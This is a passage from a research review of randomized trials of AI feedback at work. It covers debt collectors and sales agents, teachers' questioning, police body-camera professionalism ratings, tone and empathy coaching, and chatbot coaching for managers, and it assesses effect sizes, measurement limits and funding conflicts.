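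The source of the feedback, the previous month's collections and a few other details about each employee account for 96% of the variation in what employees collected. That is surprisingly high for a job in which much should depend on which debtors happen to have the money, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

### A dashboard that staff can ignore

In an experiment at a US software company, Abdulhalim, Kim and colleagues tested feedback that went straight to customer-support agents, who could choose whether to look at it. The *International Journal of Research in Marketing* published the study online in September 2026. A model estimated each customer's satisfaction from the transcript and from features such as interruptions and call length. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* that the comparison group got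 the company's usual coaching, while the other agents could also open a dashboard that showed their estimated ratings each day. Some of their dashboards also included their team's average.

Offering agents the dashboard had little effect overall. Agents improved when they chose to look at it, but they improved less if it included the team average. Nordqvist reports the direction of these effects but gives no figures.

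The gain among agents who chose to check their scores is the less reliable result, because they may have been trying harder anyway. Nordqvist points out that this gain does not prove that making everyone check would help.

The outcome was also the model's own estimate of customer satisfaction, so agents may have learned to raise those estimates more than to satisfy customers. The company could check for this by comparing the estimates with customer surveys. The check is also worth doing because three of the researchers were current or former employees and the company reviewed the material before publication.

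Comparison with colleagues might weaken feedback for several reasons. An agent who learns she is above average may relax, and one who is far below average may give up or decide the score is unfair. Comparison also draws agents' attention away from the call and toward their own ranking, which fits Kluger and DeNisi's explanation of why some feedback backfires.

The trial with volunteer tutors offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. Its messages compared each tutor's share of the talking with an average, and that share did not change, although the tutors' questioning improved. But talking less may be harder than asking better questions, so the comparison may not be the reason the share stayed the same.

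### Too much advice for some, unwelcome advice for others

An average effect can also hide differences between strong and weak performers. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports such differences in a series of randomized experiments with software that analyzed agents' conversations with customers and gave the agents feedback. *Coaching Sales Agents?* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020), the researchers' own summary, describes three experiments with two financial technology companies.

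In the first, 429 agents were coached by either the AI or a human manager. Agents ranked in the middle for performance gained the most from having the AI instead of a manager. For those at the bottom and the top, the AI was hardly better than a manager, though it may still have helped them.

The researchers found different reasons for the results of the weakest and strongest agents. The weakest got more information than they could absorb, while the strongest were the most averse to being coached by an AI. This is awkward for employers because the weakest agents have the most to learn.

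The second experiment tested a way to reduce the overload. Among 100 low-ranked agents, a version of the AI coach that gave less feedback substantially improved performance. The third tested a different remedy, having managers pass on the AI's feedback. It compared this with coaching by the AI or by a human among 451 agents from the top and bottom ranks. Both groups did best when a manager passed on the feedback, and the low-ranked agents gained more.

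The overload result seems to conflict with what happened at the lender, where longer lists of mistakes from the AI were associated with higher collections, even among new staff. This may be because a debt collector can use a recommended sentence in the next call, while a sales agent may have to work out how to apply the advice to a different customer. Some debt collectors may also have been overwhelmed without it showing in the average, because Tong and colleagues broke down their results by length of service, not ability.

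Like the debt-collection trial, Luo's experiments don't show how agents spoke to customers. They measured sales performance, and an agent can sell more by listening carefully or by being pushy. The two sets of experiments are also not fully independent, because Xueming Luo and Zheng Fang worked on both.

### What a human trainer adds

The differences between these studies may come from who received the AI's assessment. The support agents at the software company could ignore their dashboard, but the agents in the European firm had to attend meetings with their trainer. A trainer can also choose two or three points from a long list, which Luo's weakest agents seem to have needed.

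But the studies also differ in the type of call, the measure of success and the coaching that staff already had, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of who delivers the feedback. Luo's third experiment is the best evidence, because it randomly assigned agents to get feedback from the AI, a manager, or a manager passing on the AI's findings. Even in that experiment, the managers may have helped by shortening or explaining the feedback as well as by being human.

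Luo and colleagues credit the managers' interpersonal skills, but part of the benefit may come simply from employees believing that a person has assessed their work. In the lender's experiment, employees who got the AI's emails collected 6% more when the emails were labeled as a manager's, although no manager had written to them or spoken with them. Believing that the assessment came from a person seems to have made the feedback easier to accept.

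An employer can get this benefit without deceiving its staff. At the European firm, trainers sometimes showed agents the AI's charts of their progress, and agents said in interviews that they welcomed the charts. Agents and trainers also liked being able to check a trainer's opinion against data from all of an agent's calls. Fouarge and colleagues did not measure how telling agents about the AI changed its effect, so openness may have reduced the benefit. But an AI's assessment may well be less threatening when it comes from a trainer whom the agent already knows and can argue with.

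Having trainers deliver the feedback is expensive. The European firm was already paying for regular one-to-one meetings, and the software gave trainers better information to use in them. A company that bought the same software to replace its trainers would have no reason to expect the same result.

The trainer's power over staff could matter too. At the lender, the human resources department decided promotions and dismissals, and the managers who wrote feedback had no say in them. In many workplaces, the supervisor who decides who keeps their job would also pass on the AI's criticism, and staff might then put more effort into defending themselves than learning from it.

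## Does feedback on recordings change how teachers and police officers speak to people?

Feedback on recorded lessons gets teachers to ask more questions that build on or probe students' thinking. In three randomized trials, the habit that the feedback covered increased by 7% to 20%, but there is much less evidence that students learned more. Police officers' language also seems to have improved in two of three trials. But those results rest largely on ratings from the same software that gave the feedback, and officers may have been reacting to surveillance.

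The teacher and police trials measured speech more directly than most of the call-center studies, which looked mainly at sales, collections and call length.

### How software detects uptake

Two of the teaching trials gave feedback on uptake of student ideas, meaning how much a teacher builds on what students say. Suppose a student says, "I think a half is bigger than a third because you cut it fewer times." A teacher who answers "Okay, who's next?" hasn't taken up the idea. "You cut it fewer times, yes" at least repeats it. "So what happens to the pieces if you cut it ten times?" uses it to take the lesson further. Education researchers regard follow-up questions like this as an especially effective form of uptake.

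*Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a model that learned to detect uptake without labeled examples. The model learned to distinguish real pairs of a student's remark and the teacher's reply from false pairs in which the reply came from somewhere else. "Okay, who's next?" could follow almost any remark, so it would score close to 0. The question about ten cuts makes sense only after a remark about cutting, so it would score close to 1. The software counts a reply as uptake if it scores above 0.8, and it ignores student remarks of fewer than five words because they give a teacher little to build on.

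This method measures how specific a reply is to the student's remark, which is not quite the same as its quality. "No, cutting it fewer times has nothing to do with it" would probably score well too, although it dismisses the student's idea. Human annotators would count only about 62% of the replies above the cutoff as uptake, but they agree with one another about as often.

### Two trials in online teaching

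The first trial took place in 2021 in Code in Place, a free five-week programming course from Stanford University. The instructors were volunteers, mostly young technology workers with little teaching experience, and each taught a group of ten students for an hour a week. Within four days of each class, they could open a private web page that showed how much they had talked, how often they had built on students' ideas, and examples from the transcript. The page also had prompts for reflecting on the examples and planning the next class, and it stated that the feedback was not an evaluation.

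All 1,136 instructors could open their feedback page through an inconspicuous link on the course website, but the researchers emailed weekly reminders to only a randomly chosen half. Among the 918 instructors they could analyze, 71% of those who got reminders opened the feedback at least once, compared with 18% of those who didn't. The reminders raised uptake by 0.60 instances an hour, a 7% increase over the control group's average of 8.58.

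The paper's headline figure, 13%, is the estimated effect on instructors who opened the feedback because of a reminder. Averaged over everyone who was sent a reminder, whether or not they opened the feedback, the effect was 7%, or 0.603 more instances an hour. The reminders increased the share who opened it by 53.6 percentage points, and 0.603 / 0.536 = 1.125 more instances an hour, which is 13% of 8.58 an hour. An organization that only posts a link should expect a smaller effect, since few instructors found the page on their own.

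In *M-Powering Teachers*, Demszky and Liu (2023) then tested the tool with 414 mentors on Polygence, a platform where high school students do research projects with one-to-one guidance. Most of the mentors were graduate students, and they typically met each student ten times over three or four months. Only the treatment group could see the feedback. In that group, 84% of mentors opened it at least once, but the share who opened it after a given session fell from 74% at the start to about 30%. The treatment group took up students' ideas 0.57 more times an hour (about 10% more) than the control group, which averaged 5.97.

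The mentors also talked less, accounting for 69% of the talk compared with 72% in the control group. Instructors in the programming course did not talk detectably less over the whole course, and neither did the volunteer tutors in the 2026 trial. Group size may explain the difference, because only one student can fill the silence when a mentor stops talking, while students in a group can each wait for someone else to speak. But the mentoring also lasted longer and covered topics the students had chosen, which could explain the difference instead.

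The same model gave the feedback and measured the result, so it matters how people raised their scores. They could do so easily by repeating students' words, which the model tends to count as uptake. Instructors in the programming course asked 6% more questions and did not repeat students' words significantly more often, which suggests they were doing more than parroting. The evidence for the mentors is less clear, because they repeated students' words 6% more often and the 6% increase in their questions was significant only at the 10% level.

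The two trials also differed in who benefited more. Mentors who began with below-average uptake improved more than the rest. In the programming course, the estimated gain was larger for instructors who already did well, though the difference was small and uncertain. Demszky and her colleagues suggest that a report showing no uptake may have discouraged some instructors.

### A trial in ordinary classrooms

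School classrooms are noisier than video calls, and schoolteachers have more settled habits than volunteers. *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested feedback with 224 mathematics and science teachers in Utah. The feedback covered "focusing questions", such as "How do you know that?", which press students to explain or reflect on their thinking.

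The teachers recorded lessons with a phone app from the company TeachFX, which sent everyone an automated report on things like talking time. A randomly chosen half also got a weekly email about their focusing questions. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding the email to the report, and a comparison with no feedback at all might have given a different result.

The researchers' earlier working paper, *Improving Teachers’ Questioning Quality through Automated Feedback* (2023), describes the email, which gave the number of focusing questions in the previous week's recordings and quoted up to three good ones. Software found the questions, but two experienced mathematics coaches chose which to quote. Their judgment may explain part of the effect, so a fully automatic version might do worse.

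Teachers opened the emails 53% to 65% of the time. Teachers in the treatment group asked about 4.5 more focusing questions an hour than those in the control group, who asked 22.6, a difference of 20%. This gain is larger than those in the two online trials, perhaps because asking a question like "How do you know that?" takes less skill than building on an unexpected remark. The feedback had no detectable effect on any other teaching practice, including uptake.

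The result applies to teachers who kept using the app. The researchers randomly assigned 523 teachers, and the published analysis includes 224 of them. Dropout was similar in both groups, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a school that gave the app to its whole staff could expect a smaller average change. These teachers also had an unusual incentive to keep recording, because TeachFX entered those who recorded every week in raffles for $250 gift cards.

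Interviews with 13 teachers help explain the patchy use. Some in the treatment group didn't know about the emails. Others doubted the accuracy of the transcripts, worried about privacy or had no time. Those who had read the feedback found it useful for reflecting on their questions.

### What students gained

The table shows the main student outcomes from the three trials. The figures for the programming course are estimated effects on students whose instructors opened the feedback because of a reminder. The Utah figures come from the working paper.

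| Trial | Student outcome | Control group | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming course | Second assignment completed | 52.9% | +3.5 points (p < 0.10) |
| | Third assignment completed | 33.3% | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| | Classes attended | 38.0% | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| | Answered the course survey | 15.6% | +3.1 points (p < 0.05) |
| Mentoring | Would recommend the program (0–10) | 8.09 | +0.31 (p < 0.05) |
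| | More excited about academic future (0–10) | 8.16 | +0.39 (p < 0.05) |
| | Rating of the mentor (5 stars) | 4.87 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| | Work published or presented | 10.7% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Utah classrooms | Instances of student reasoning per hour | 2.90 | +0.66 (not significant) |
| | Students' share of the talk | 16.0% | +0.1 points (not significant) |

None of these trials tested what students had learned. The best evidence from the programming course is the small rise in completion of the second assignment, which could be due to chance. Course ratings did not change significantly, though Demszky and colleagues plausibly treat answering the survey as a sign of satisfaction, since almost everyone who answered gave the course a high rating.

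The students with mentors were more positive about the program and their own academic future, but not about their mentors. If better conversations with mentors were the cause, we would expect mentor ratings to rise too, although the average was already so high that it had little room to do so. Answers about the academic future are missing for about a third of the projects. Demszky has disclosed a financial relationship with Polygence.

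In Utah, the researchers had good reason to expect students to reason aloud more often, because before the feedback began, students whose teachers asked more focusing questions expressed much more reasoning (a correlation of 0.61). Student reasoning increased by an estimated 0.66 instances an hour, or 23% of the control average. That is proportionally as large as the gain in questions, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no increase. The app transcribed only about 40% of student talk on average, so a real improvement would have been hard to detect.

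The trial with volunteer tutors, which had clearer audio from video calls, did find an increase in learners' reasoning. Together, the two trials make it fairly likely that better questions draw out more reasoning. The Utah result for talking time is more likely to reflect little or no real effect, because the margin of error runs from a fall of about two percentage points in students' share of talking time to a rise of about two and a half, which rules out a large change.

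### How software rates police officers

Police departments have far more recordings than schools but almost no time to watch them. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, says in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that people often review less than 5% of body-camera footage. All three police trials used the company Truleo's software, which analyzes the audio of every recording.

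The software converts the speech to text and labels what officers say. Popular Science's *Police are paying for AI to analyze body cam audio for ‘professionalism’* lists labels such as "formality", "explanation", "directed profanity" and "threat". A polite request for a driver's license counts in an officer's favor, and a threat to break someone's legs counts against them. According to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024), an officer who uses more than 25 words to explain something earns points for professionalism.

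The software emails praise to officers when it rates an encounter as highly professional, or when an officer stays patient with someone who is angry. It also flags incidents for supervisors to review. The ratings are based on text, so they can miss a sarcastic tone or a hand on a holster. However, *Artificial intelligence in police research* found some agreement between measures by AI and by human observers.

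### Aurora and Richland County

Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026), in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, report two randomized trials whose plans they registered in advance. One was in the police department of Aurora, Colorado, which was under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform. The other was in the sheriff's office of Richland County, South Carolina, which had no outside oversight. Substandard conduct fell significantly in Aurora, and highly professional conduct became more common in Richland County.

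The best-known figure from Aurora comes from an early summary that predates the published paper. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* cited this summary, in which profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers between July and December 2023. Truleo's *Study*, a press release, rounded this to "nearly 60%" and reported that professional behavior rose by 82% in a trial with 180 Richland deputies. The published paper's abstract calls the findings "mixed but positive" and gives no percentages.

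A 57% fall is hard to interpret without knowing how much conduct changed in the control group, especially in Aurora, where the department was under pressure to reform anyway. The published finding is more reliable than the early 57% figure because it comes from a randomized comparison.

The size of the benefit also depends on how common the incidents were. If two in every 100 encounters included abusive language, a 57% reduction would prevent about one abusive encounter in 100. That could still be worth paying for, since one threat can do lasting harm, but the average traffic stop would change little.

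Adams and colleagues think each department's circumstances explain why the two results differ. In the press release, Adams describes the software as improving the worst conduct in a troubled agency and the best conduct in one already doing well. This makes sense, because an agency with little bad conduct has little to eliminate. But with only two agencies, the difference could equally be due to their leadership, local policies or chance. The case for the software would be stronger if both had improved in the same way.

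### A smaller trial in Arizona

White and colleagues tested the same software for six months in the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, which together had just under 100 officers. They report in *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* that in both departments, officers with the software were more likely to get high professionalism ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant. A trial this small could easily miss a moderate improvement.

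Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that combined the departments. The combined results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons, which account for the higher chance of a false positive when a study tests many outcomes. The researchers looked at professionalism, force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations. If the software affected none of these six outcomes and they were unrelated, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008.

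The researchers also suggest considering Bayesian probabilities, which estimate how likely it is that the software helped. A police chief may find that estimate more useful than a result of "not significant", since the chief has to decide either way. But Bayesian probabilities don't by themselves correct for having many outcomes to choose from, and use of force is so rare that a few incidents can change the result in a small department. The finding justifies a larger trial with force as the main outcome, but it is too early to expect fewer injuries.

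All three police trials received funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization. It discloses that it has also supported Truleo and local governments that want to use Truleo's products, which is another reason for researchers with other funding to repeat the trials. In *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) also call for independent tests of its benefits.

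### Feedback or surveillance?

In the teaching trials, the change is fairly easy to attribute to feedback. The control groups also recorded their lessons and software analyzed them, so being recorded cannot explain the difference. In the online trials, the feedback was private, so instructors did not need to impress a boss.

In the Arizona trial, officers in the treatment group could be responding to praise, to information about their own conduct or to the belief that someone was finally checking the footage. The paper's title refers to the last of these. Supporters of body cameras hoped for a "civilizing effect", in which officers behave better because they expect someone to review the video, but people watch so little of it that officers have little reason to expect this. If the software works by creating that expectation, a department might get much the same result by announcing that an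 AI reviews everything, without giving officers any feedback. Comparing officers who have the software with officers who don't cannot show which explanation is right.

Some evidence suggests that feedback itself changed how officers behaved. White says that officers in Arizona knew what would earn them a praise email, and that some began explaining more to the people they stopped. The rise in highly professional conduct in Richland County also fits this explanation, because an officer who only wanted to stay out of trouble could just stop swearing. The fall in bad conduct in Aurora could be due to either feedback or officers wanting to stay out of trouble.

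Whatever the cause, the officers improved mostly on measures the software defines. Truleo produced the professionalism ratings in Arizona, and the Aurora and Richland results concern the same kind of low and high professionalism. Use of force and complaints are more independent measures because they do not depend on how the software rates an officer's words. Complaints also come closer to measuring how the public felt about being stopped, though many people who feel badly treated never file one.

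Some officers told Adams's team that they were deliberately meeting the software's criteria. Adams wonders whether this matters if the behavior improves. Often it doesn't, because a driver who hears a clear reason for being stopped benefits even if the officer gives it only to earn a rating. Stanford researchers who analyzed nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland found that encounters escalated more often when officers opened with orders instead of reasons, according to NHPR. Officers may also give more orders when they already expect trouble, however. But "You were doing 50 in a 30 zone" is a good explanation in eight words, and adding 18 more to satisfy the software doesn't make an officer more respectful.

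## Does feedback on tone change how people write to one another?

People who practice consoling a simulated upset colleague by text, with AI feedback on their attempts, write more supportive messages within minutes. But no trial seems to have shown that feedback on tone changes what people later write to real colleagues without AI help. Most of the evidence from real workplaces is about AI that supplies the wording. This makes messages warmer while the AI is in use, but readers can trust senders somewhat less if they know or suspect AI was used.

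### One curt email, three kinds of help

Suppose a manager drafts this email: "Tom, I still don't have the Q3 figures. You said Tuesday. I need them today."

She could ask an AI to comment on the draft. She might learn that the draft sounds like an accusation and doesn't explain the rush. She would then have to decide what to change, and might add that the board meets tomorrow.

She could instead accept a suggested rewrite: "Hi Tom, hope you're well! Could you share the Q3 figures when you get a chance?" Accepting it takes one click and the message sounds friendlier, but it leaves out the deadline, and she gets no practice in wording the request herself.

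Or she could rehearse with an AI that plays Tom. When she types her message, the simulated Tom replies that the sales team has twice sent him the wrong data. Afterward, she gets feedback that she pressed him for the figures before asking what had gone wrong. She then writes the real email on her own.

The comment and the rehearsal are AI feedback, and both leave the writing to her. The rewrite is AI assistance. Many products, including Copilot in Outlook, combine the two. Grammarly's writing software identifies a draft's tone but also suggests replacement wording. In Grammarly's own example, "I think we should be able to" becomes "We can." The change makes the writer sound more confident, but it also commits them to something they weren't sure they could do.

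### Tone checkers remain largely untested

No controlled trial of a tone checker, such as Grammarly's or Outlook's, seems to have measured how people write to colleagues once they no longer have it. Grammarly monitored more than 450 workers in a study of correctness, clarity, tone and compliance with company guidelines, and reports that using its own software makes communication more accurate and compliant. Besides coming from the vendor, this finding concerns people who had the tool, so it can't show whether they learned anything from it.

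In *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025), civil servants found messages more polite and respectful after an AI had modified them. The AI did the rewriting, so this finding doesn't show that the senders themselves became more polite.

Ben-Zion and Lazebnik (2026) also study assistance in *Playful AI in Professional Email*, a field experiment with 121 employees that tests whether AI-assisted writing changes how recipients behave. It uses a crossover design, in which each person takes part under more than one condition. Such designs work best when nothing carries over from one condition to the next, so a lasting change in someone's own style would be a complication rather than the result they were looking for.

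Testing AI comments separately from AI rewriting is not difficult. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people judge AI that flatters them, participants draft an email alone, ask an AI for feedback at least twice and make all the revisions themselves. They may not ask the AI for replacement paragraphs. A trial of tone feedback could use the same procedure and then have participants write one more email without AI. If readers who didn't know which participants had received comments preferred the final emails from those who had, the comments would have taught people something.

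### Practicing on a simulated colleague

The third kind of help has much better evidence. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, report a randomized experiment with 968 American adults, recruited online to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant had three text chats of about four minutes with GPT-4o, a language model playing someone in distress. Three of the five possible scenarios were about work: losing a job, missing a promotion and feeling undervalued. The other two were a parent's cancer diagnosis and a parent's death.

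The control group went straight from one chat to the next. A second group watched two videos, totaling 92 seconds, in which a communication expert explained how to comfort a friend. A third got written feedback, averaging 122 words, from an AI coach after each of the first two chats and could ask it questions. The fourth group got both the videos and the coach.

The coach was also GPT-4o, and it followed instructions the researchers developed with an expert who has trained health professionals for more than 20 years. It encouraged three behaviors and discouraged three others. The table shows how much each behavior changed compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

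| Behavior | Videos | AI coach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | +0.20 | +0.59 | +0.56 |
| Validating emotions | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Showing understanding | +0.25 | +0.46 | +0.58 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Turning the conversation to oneself | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.22 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Dismissing emotions | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |

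The coach raised the combined score for the six behaviors by 0.98 standard deviations, or about 2.9 points on a scale from −12 to 12. The videos raised it by 0.55 standard deviations, and the coach and videos together raised it by 1.26. The videos took a minute and a half, yet they produced more than half of the coach's overall gain and reduced unsolicited advice as much as the coach did. The coach was better mainly at getting people to ask questions and respond to what they heard.

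In the first chat, one participant who improved a great deal told someone whose mother had cancer to "take a leave of absence first." In the third chat, after two rounds of feedback, the same participant asked a bereaved son, "what did you want him to know the most?"

Coaching also changed the chats about work. Advice-giving was 5.1 percentage points less common in coached participants' later chats about work than in everyone's first chats, and 3.8 points less common in their later chats about illness or death.

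Kumar and colleagues checked whether each person's score had changed by more than measurement error could explain. By that standard, 22% of people with the coach improved, compared with 9% of those who watched the videos and 3% of the control group. Others may have improved a little, but the test is strict because three short chats give a noisy measure of each person. Only 0.4% of coached participants clearly got worse, which is reassuring given how often feedback has backfired in other research.

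Participants reused one of the coach's suggested phrases in full in only about 1% of later chats, though roughly a quarter of the chats contained at least three consecutive words from one, such as "it sounds like." Their messages also stayed far more varied than those AI models wrote in the same role.

In that comparison, GPT-4o itself gave a fair amount of advice when it played the supporter, with a median score of 3 out of 5 for this fault, while three newer models had a median of 1. The coach's warnings against giving advice therefore probably came more from the expert's instructions than from the model's usual way of writing. A company that just asked a chatbot to "help staff be more empathetic" might get a worse coach.

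### Who judged the improvement

The same model, GPT-4o, played the person in distress, coached the participant and scored the chats, which could exaggerate the gain.

To check the model's scores, the researchers asked 150 people which transcript in each pair would make someone feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, people picked the higher-scored transcript 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The figure rose to 73% for a gap of five points and 93% for ten. The scores therefore seem to reflect something people value, at least when the gap is large.

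But this did not test the coaching directly, because the researchers chose transcripts to cover the whole range of scores, not to compare people who had been coached with people who hadn't. They estimate that an observer would prefer a chat from after the coaching about two-thirds of the time. However, their statistical model predicts 51% for a one-point gap and 65% for a five-point gap, which implies about 58% for the 2.9-point gain from coaching, a modest improvement on the 50% expected by chance.

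None of the outcomes came from a real conversation. The simulated partners also suited the training unusually well, because in their background stories, encouragement from friends had not helped and they needed someone to acknowledge their pain. A real colleague who has missed a promotion may want that too, or may want advice on getting the next one. The coach told people to ask before giving advice, but they had little chance to practice this with characters written to want sympathy. The experiment took only about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether the skill lasts.

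The study provides stronger evidence that people need some kind of outside feedback. In 87% of self-assessments after their chats, participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much," while GPT-4o judged that they had done so effectively in only 9%. GPT-4o may score harshly, but that can't explain why participants' ratings of themselves were almost unrelated to its scores. People who describe themselves as empathetic did no better. Someone who feels sympathy for a colleague may assume that their message conveys it.

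### When AI supplies the reply

Zhang and Narayandas (2025), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, studied assistance in real conversations on a much larger scale. Their data cover more than 250,000 chats and 138 customer service agents at a food subscription company. During 2021 the company introduced a tool that suggested replies to customers' messages. Like the European financial firm, it staggered the rollout, and agents' start dates had no clear relation to their experience or speed.

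*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute summary of the study, reports that agents with the tool replied 22% faster and sent more messages. Their messages, as classified by a language model, also conveyed more empathy, information and solutions, with the largest gain in empathy.

Customers were in a better mood by the end of their chats, with the sentiment of their last message about 0.45 points higher on a scale with a maximum of 2, after adjustment for their mood at the start. Another method, which averaged separate estimates for agents who started on different dates, gave an increase of 0.28, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

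The agents probably did not learn to write more warmly. The benefit appeared as soon as they got the tool and then stayed about the same, as we would expect if the tool was supplying better wording. If agents had also been learning the style, the benefit might have grown, although they could also have relied less on the suggestions as they learned. Zhang and Narayandas measured the effect only while the tool was on, so their study can't show whether agents learned.

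Warmer wording also has limits. Customers with repeat complaints got quicker answers but were hardly any happier, because the agents could not fix the underlying problem. When offered credits, one customer who kept receiving incorrect deliveries replied that this was "not a solution."

Very fast replies could even do harm when customers had reached an agent only after a chatbot failed to help them, because they suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved these customers' mood.

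### How readers judge people who use AI

An older study shows that using AI and seeming to use it can have very different effects. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested Google's "smart replies," short suggested answers that people can send with a tap. They had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a problem by text and randomly chose who could use the suggestions. Participants couldn't see whether their partners had them.

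When people used more smart replies, their partners found them more cooperative and felt closer to them. But people rated partners they *suspected* of using smart replies as less cooperative, less friendly and more domineering. These suspicions were weakly related to actual use (a correlation of 0.22).

There is stronger evidence for the benefit of actual use, because access to the suggestions was randomly assigned. Suspected use is only correlated with poor ratings. A partner who sends bland or abrupt messages may seem both uncooperative and machine-like, in which case the messages would be causing the poor rating, not the suspicion.

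A second experiment, with 291 pairs, bears more directly on whether AI changes how people write. Some pairs got only positive suggested messages, such as "I like it," and others only negative ones, such as "I don't get it." Negative suggestions made the conversations more negative, but the messages people wrote themselves hardly differed in tone between the groups.

The first experiment did find one effect on people's own writing. People typed more positive messages when their partner used more smart replies. Warm wording may therefore spread because recipients answer in kind, even if the sender learns nothing. The participants were strangers who chatted for about seven minutes, though, and longtime colleagues might react differently to sudden enthusiasm.

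*Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere, caring* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey experiment by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman with 1,158 American professionals. Each participant read about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals, supposedly sent by either the participant or their supervisor. The amount of AI help ranged from light editing to writing most of the message from a short prompt.

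According to TUN's *Is Using AI for Workplace Communication Damaging Your Credibility?*, 83% of participants considered a supervisor's email sincere when the supervisor had used little AI, but only 40% to 52% did when the supervisor had used a lot. The share who found it professional fell from 95% to 69% to 73%. Some participants called heavy use lazy or dishonest, although most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI for such an email.

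Participants were more forgiving of AI use when they imagined doing it themselves. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* calls this a "perception gap" between messages from managers and messages from employees. A manager who finds her own AI-written praise acceptable may therefore misjudge how her team will take it.

These figures probably overstate the penalty in an ordinary office, because the researchers told participants how much AI the sender had used. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), readers who were told nothing about AI formed almost the same impression of a sender as readers who knew a person had written the whole message. They apparently didn't consider that AI might be involved, even though almost half of the participants had recently used it to write to someone. Readers may have become more suspicious since then. The survey also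 covered only praise, and people might object less to AI use in a reminder about expenses.

One explanation for the penalty is that AI help makes a message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this with hypothetical messages that either apologized or blamed someone, with or without a label saying AI had helped. Readers learned less about the sender's character from labeled messages. Senders therefore get less credit for warmth when AI helps them apologize, but blaming someone with AI help may also damage their reputation less.

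*Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and relationships, concludes that readers object less to the use of AI than to the sense that the sender has handed over the effort. If so, the manager writing to Tom should lose less trust by revising her own email after the AI comments on it than by sending the AI's rewrite. The high sincerity ratings for lightly edited messages are consistent with this, but they are only indirect evidence about comments, because in light editing the AI still supplies some of the wording.

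## Does an AI coach change how managers lead?

No trial seems to have shown that an AI coach changes how managers treat their staff. In the most relevant trial, human coaches helped managers make progress on their own goals, while a chatbot had no clear effect. Studies of other tools mostly report how often managers use them or how useful they find the feedback.

Companies use AI with managers in three ways. Take a manager who talks too much in one-to-one meetings. A goal-setting chatbot could ask what she wants to change and check each week whether she has done it, but it would rely only on her own account. Software that listens to her meetings could show that she answered four of her own questions. Other software analyzes her team's work and drafts feedback for her to pass on, which may help her staff without giving her feedback on her own behavior.

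Only software that listens to a manager's meetings gives her AI feedback in the full sense, but the best trials of AI for managers have tested goal-setting chatbots.

### Human coaches against a chatbot

In *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) randomly assigned 114 middle and senior managers, nearly all at a multinational education company, to a human coach, a chatbot or a waiting list. In May 2024, managers with a human coach had four weekly one-hour sessions over Zoom, and the researchers asked those with the chatbot to use it for an hour a week. Managers on the waiting list got a human coach in June. The study took about three months, and the researchers did not preregister it.

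The human coaches averaged 14.5 years of experience. The chatbot was a custom WhatsApp program built only to help people reach goals. It followed a script about setting goals and reflecting on them, and used generative AI to fit its questions to the conversation.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how the two coached groups differed from the waiting-list group at the end of May. All the measures are the managers' own ratings.

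| Outcome | Human coach | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Success on first goal | +0.63 | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Success on second goal | +0.75 | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Belief in one's own ability to cope | +0.58 | +0.66 |
| Perceived stress | −0.52 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Psychological hardiness | +0.26 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |

Managers with a human coach rated their success on the first goal at 65% on average, compared with 55% for those with the chatbot and 50% for those on the waiting list. The chatbot's one significant result, on belief in one's ability to cope, was probably due to chance. The chatbot group's average rose by only 0.05 standard deviations between April and the end of May, and the difference between groups disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

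After the waiting-list group got human coaches in June, its members reported more success on their goals too. The chatbot group had still not improved significantly on any outcome by early July.

The evidence that human coaches did better than the chatbot is weaker than it looks in the table, which compares both groups with the waiting list but not with each other. The published averages imply that human coaches were ahead by about 0.4 standard deviations on the first goal and 0.5 on the second. With 38 people in one group and 37 in the other, a difference has to reach about 0.46 standard deviations to be significant, so only the second would be significant, and only narrowly.

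The trial also doesn't show that the chatbot was useless. The researchers planned for an effect of 0.70 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of program. The chatbot's effect on the first goal was 0.20, with a margin of error from roughly −0.25 to +0.65. That range includes both slight harm and an effect as large as the human coaches'.

### Few managers used the chatbot much

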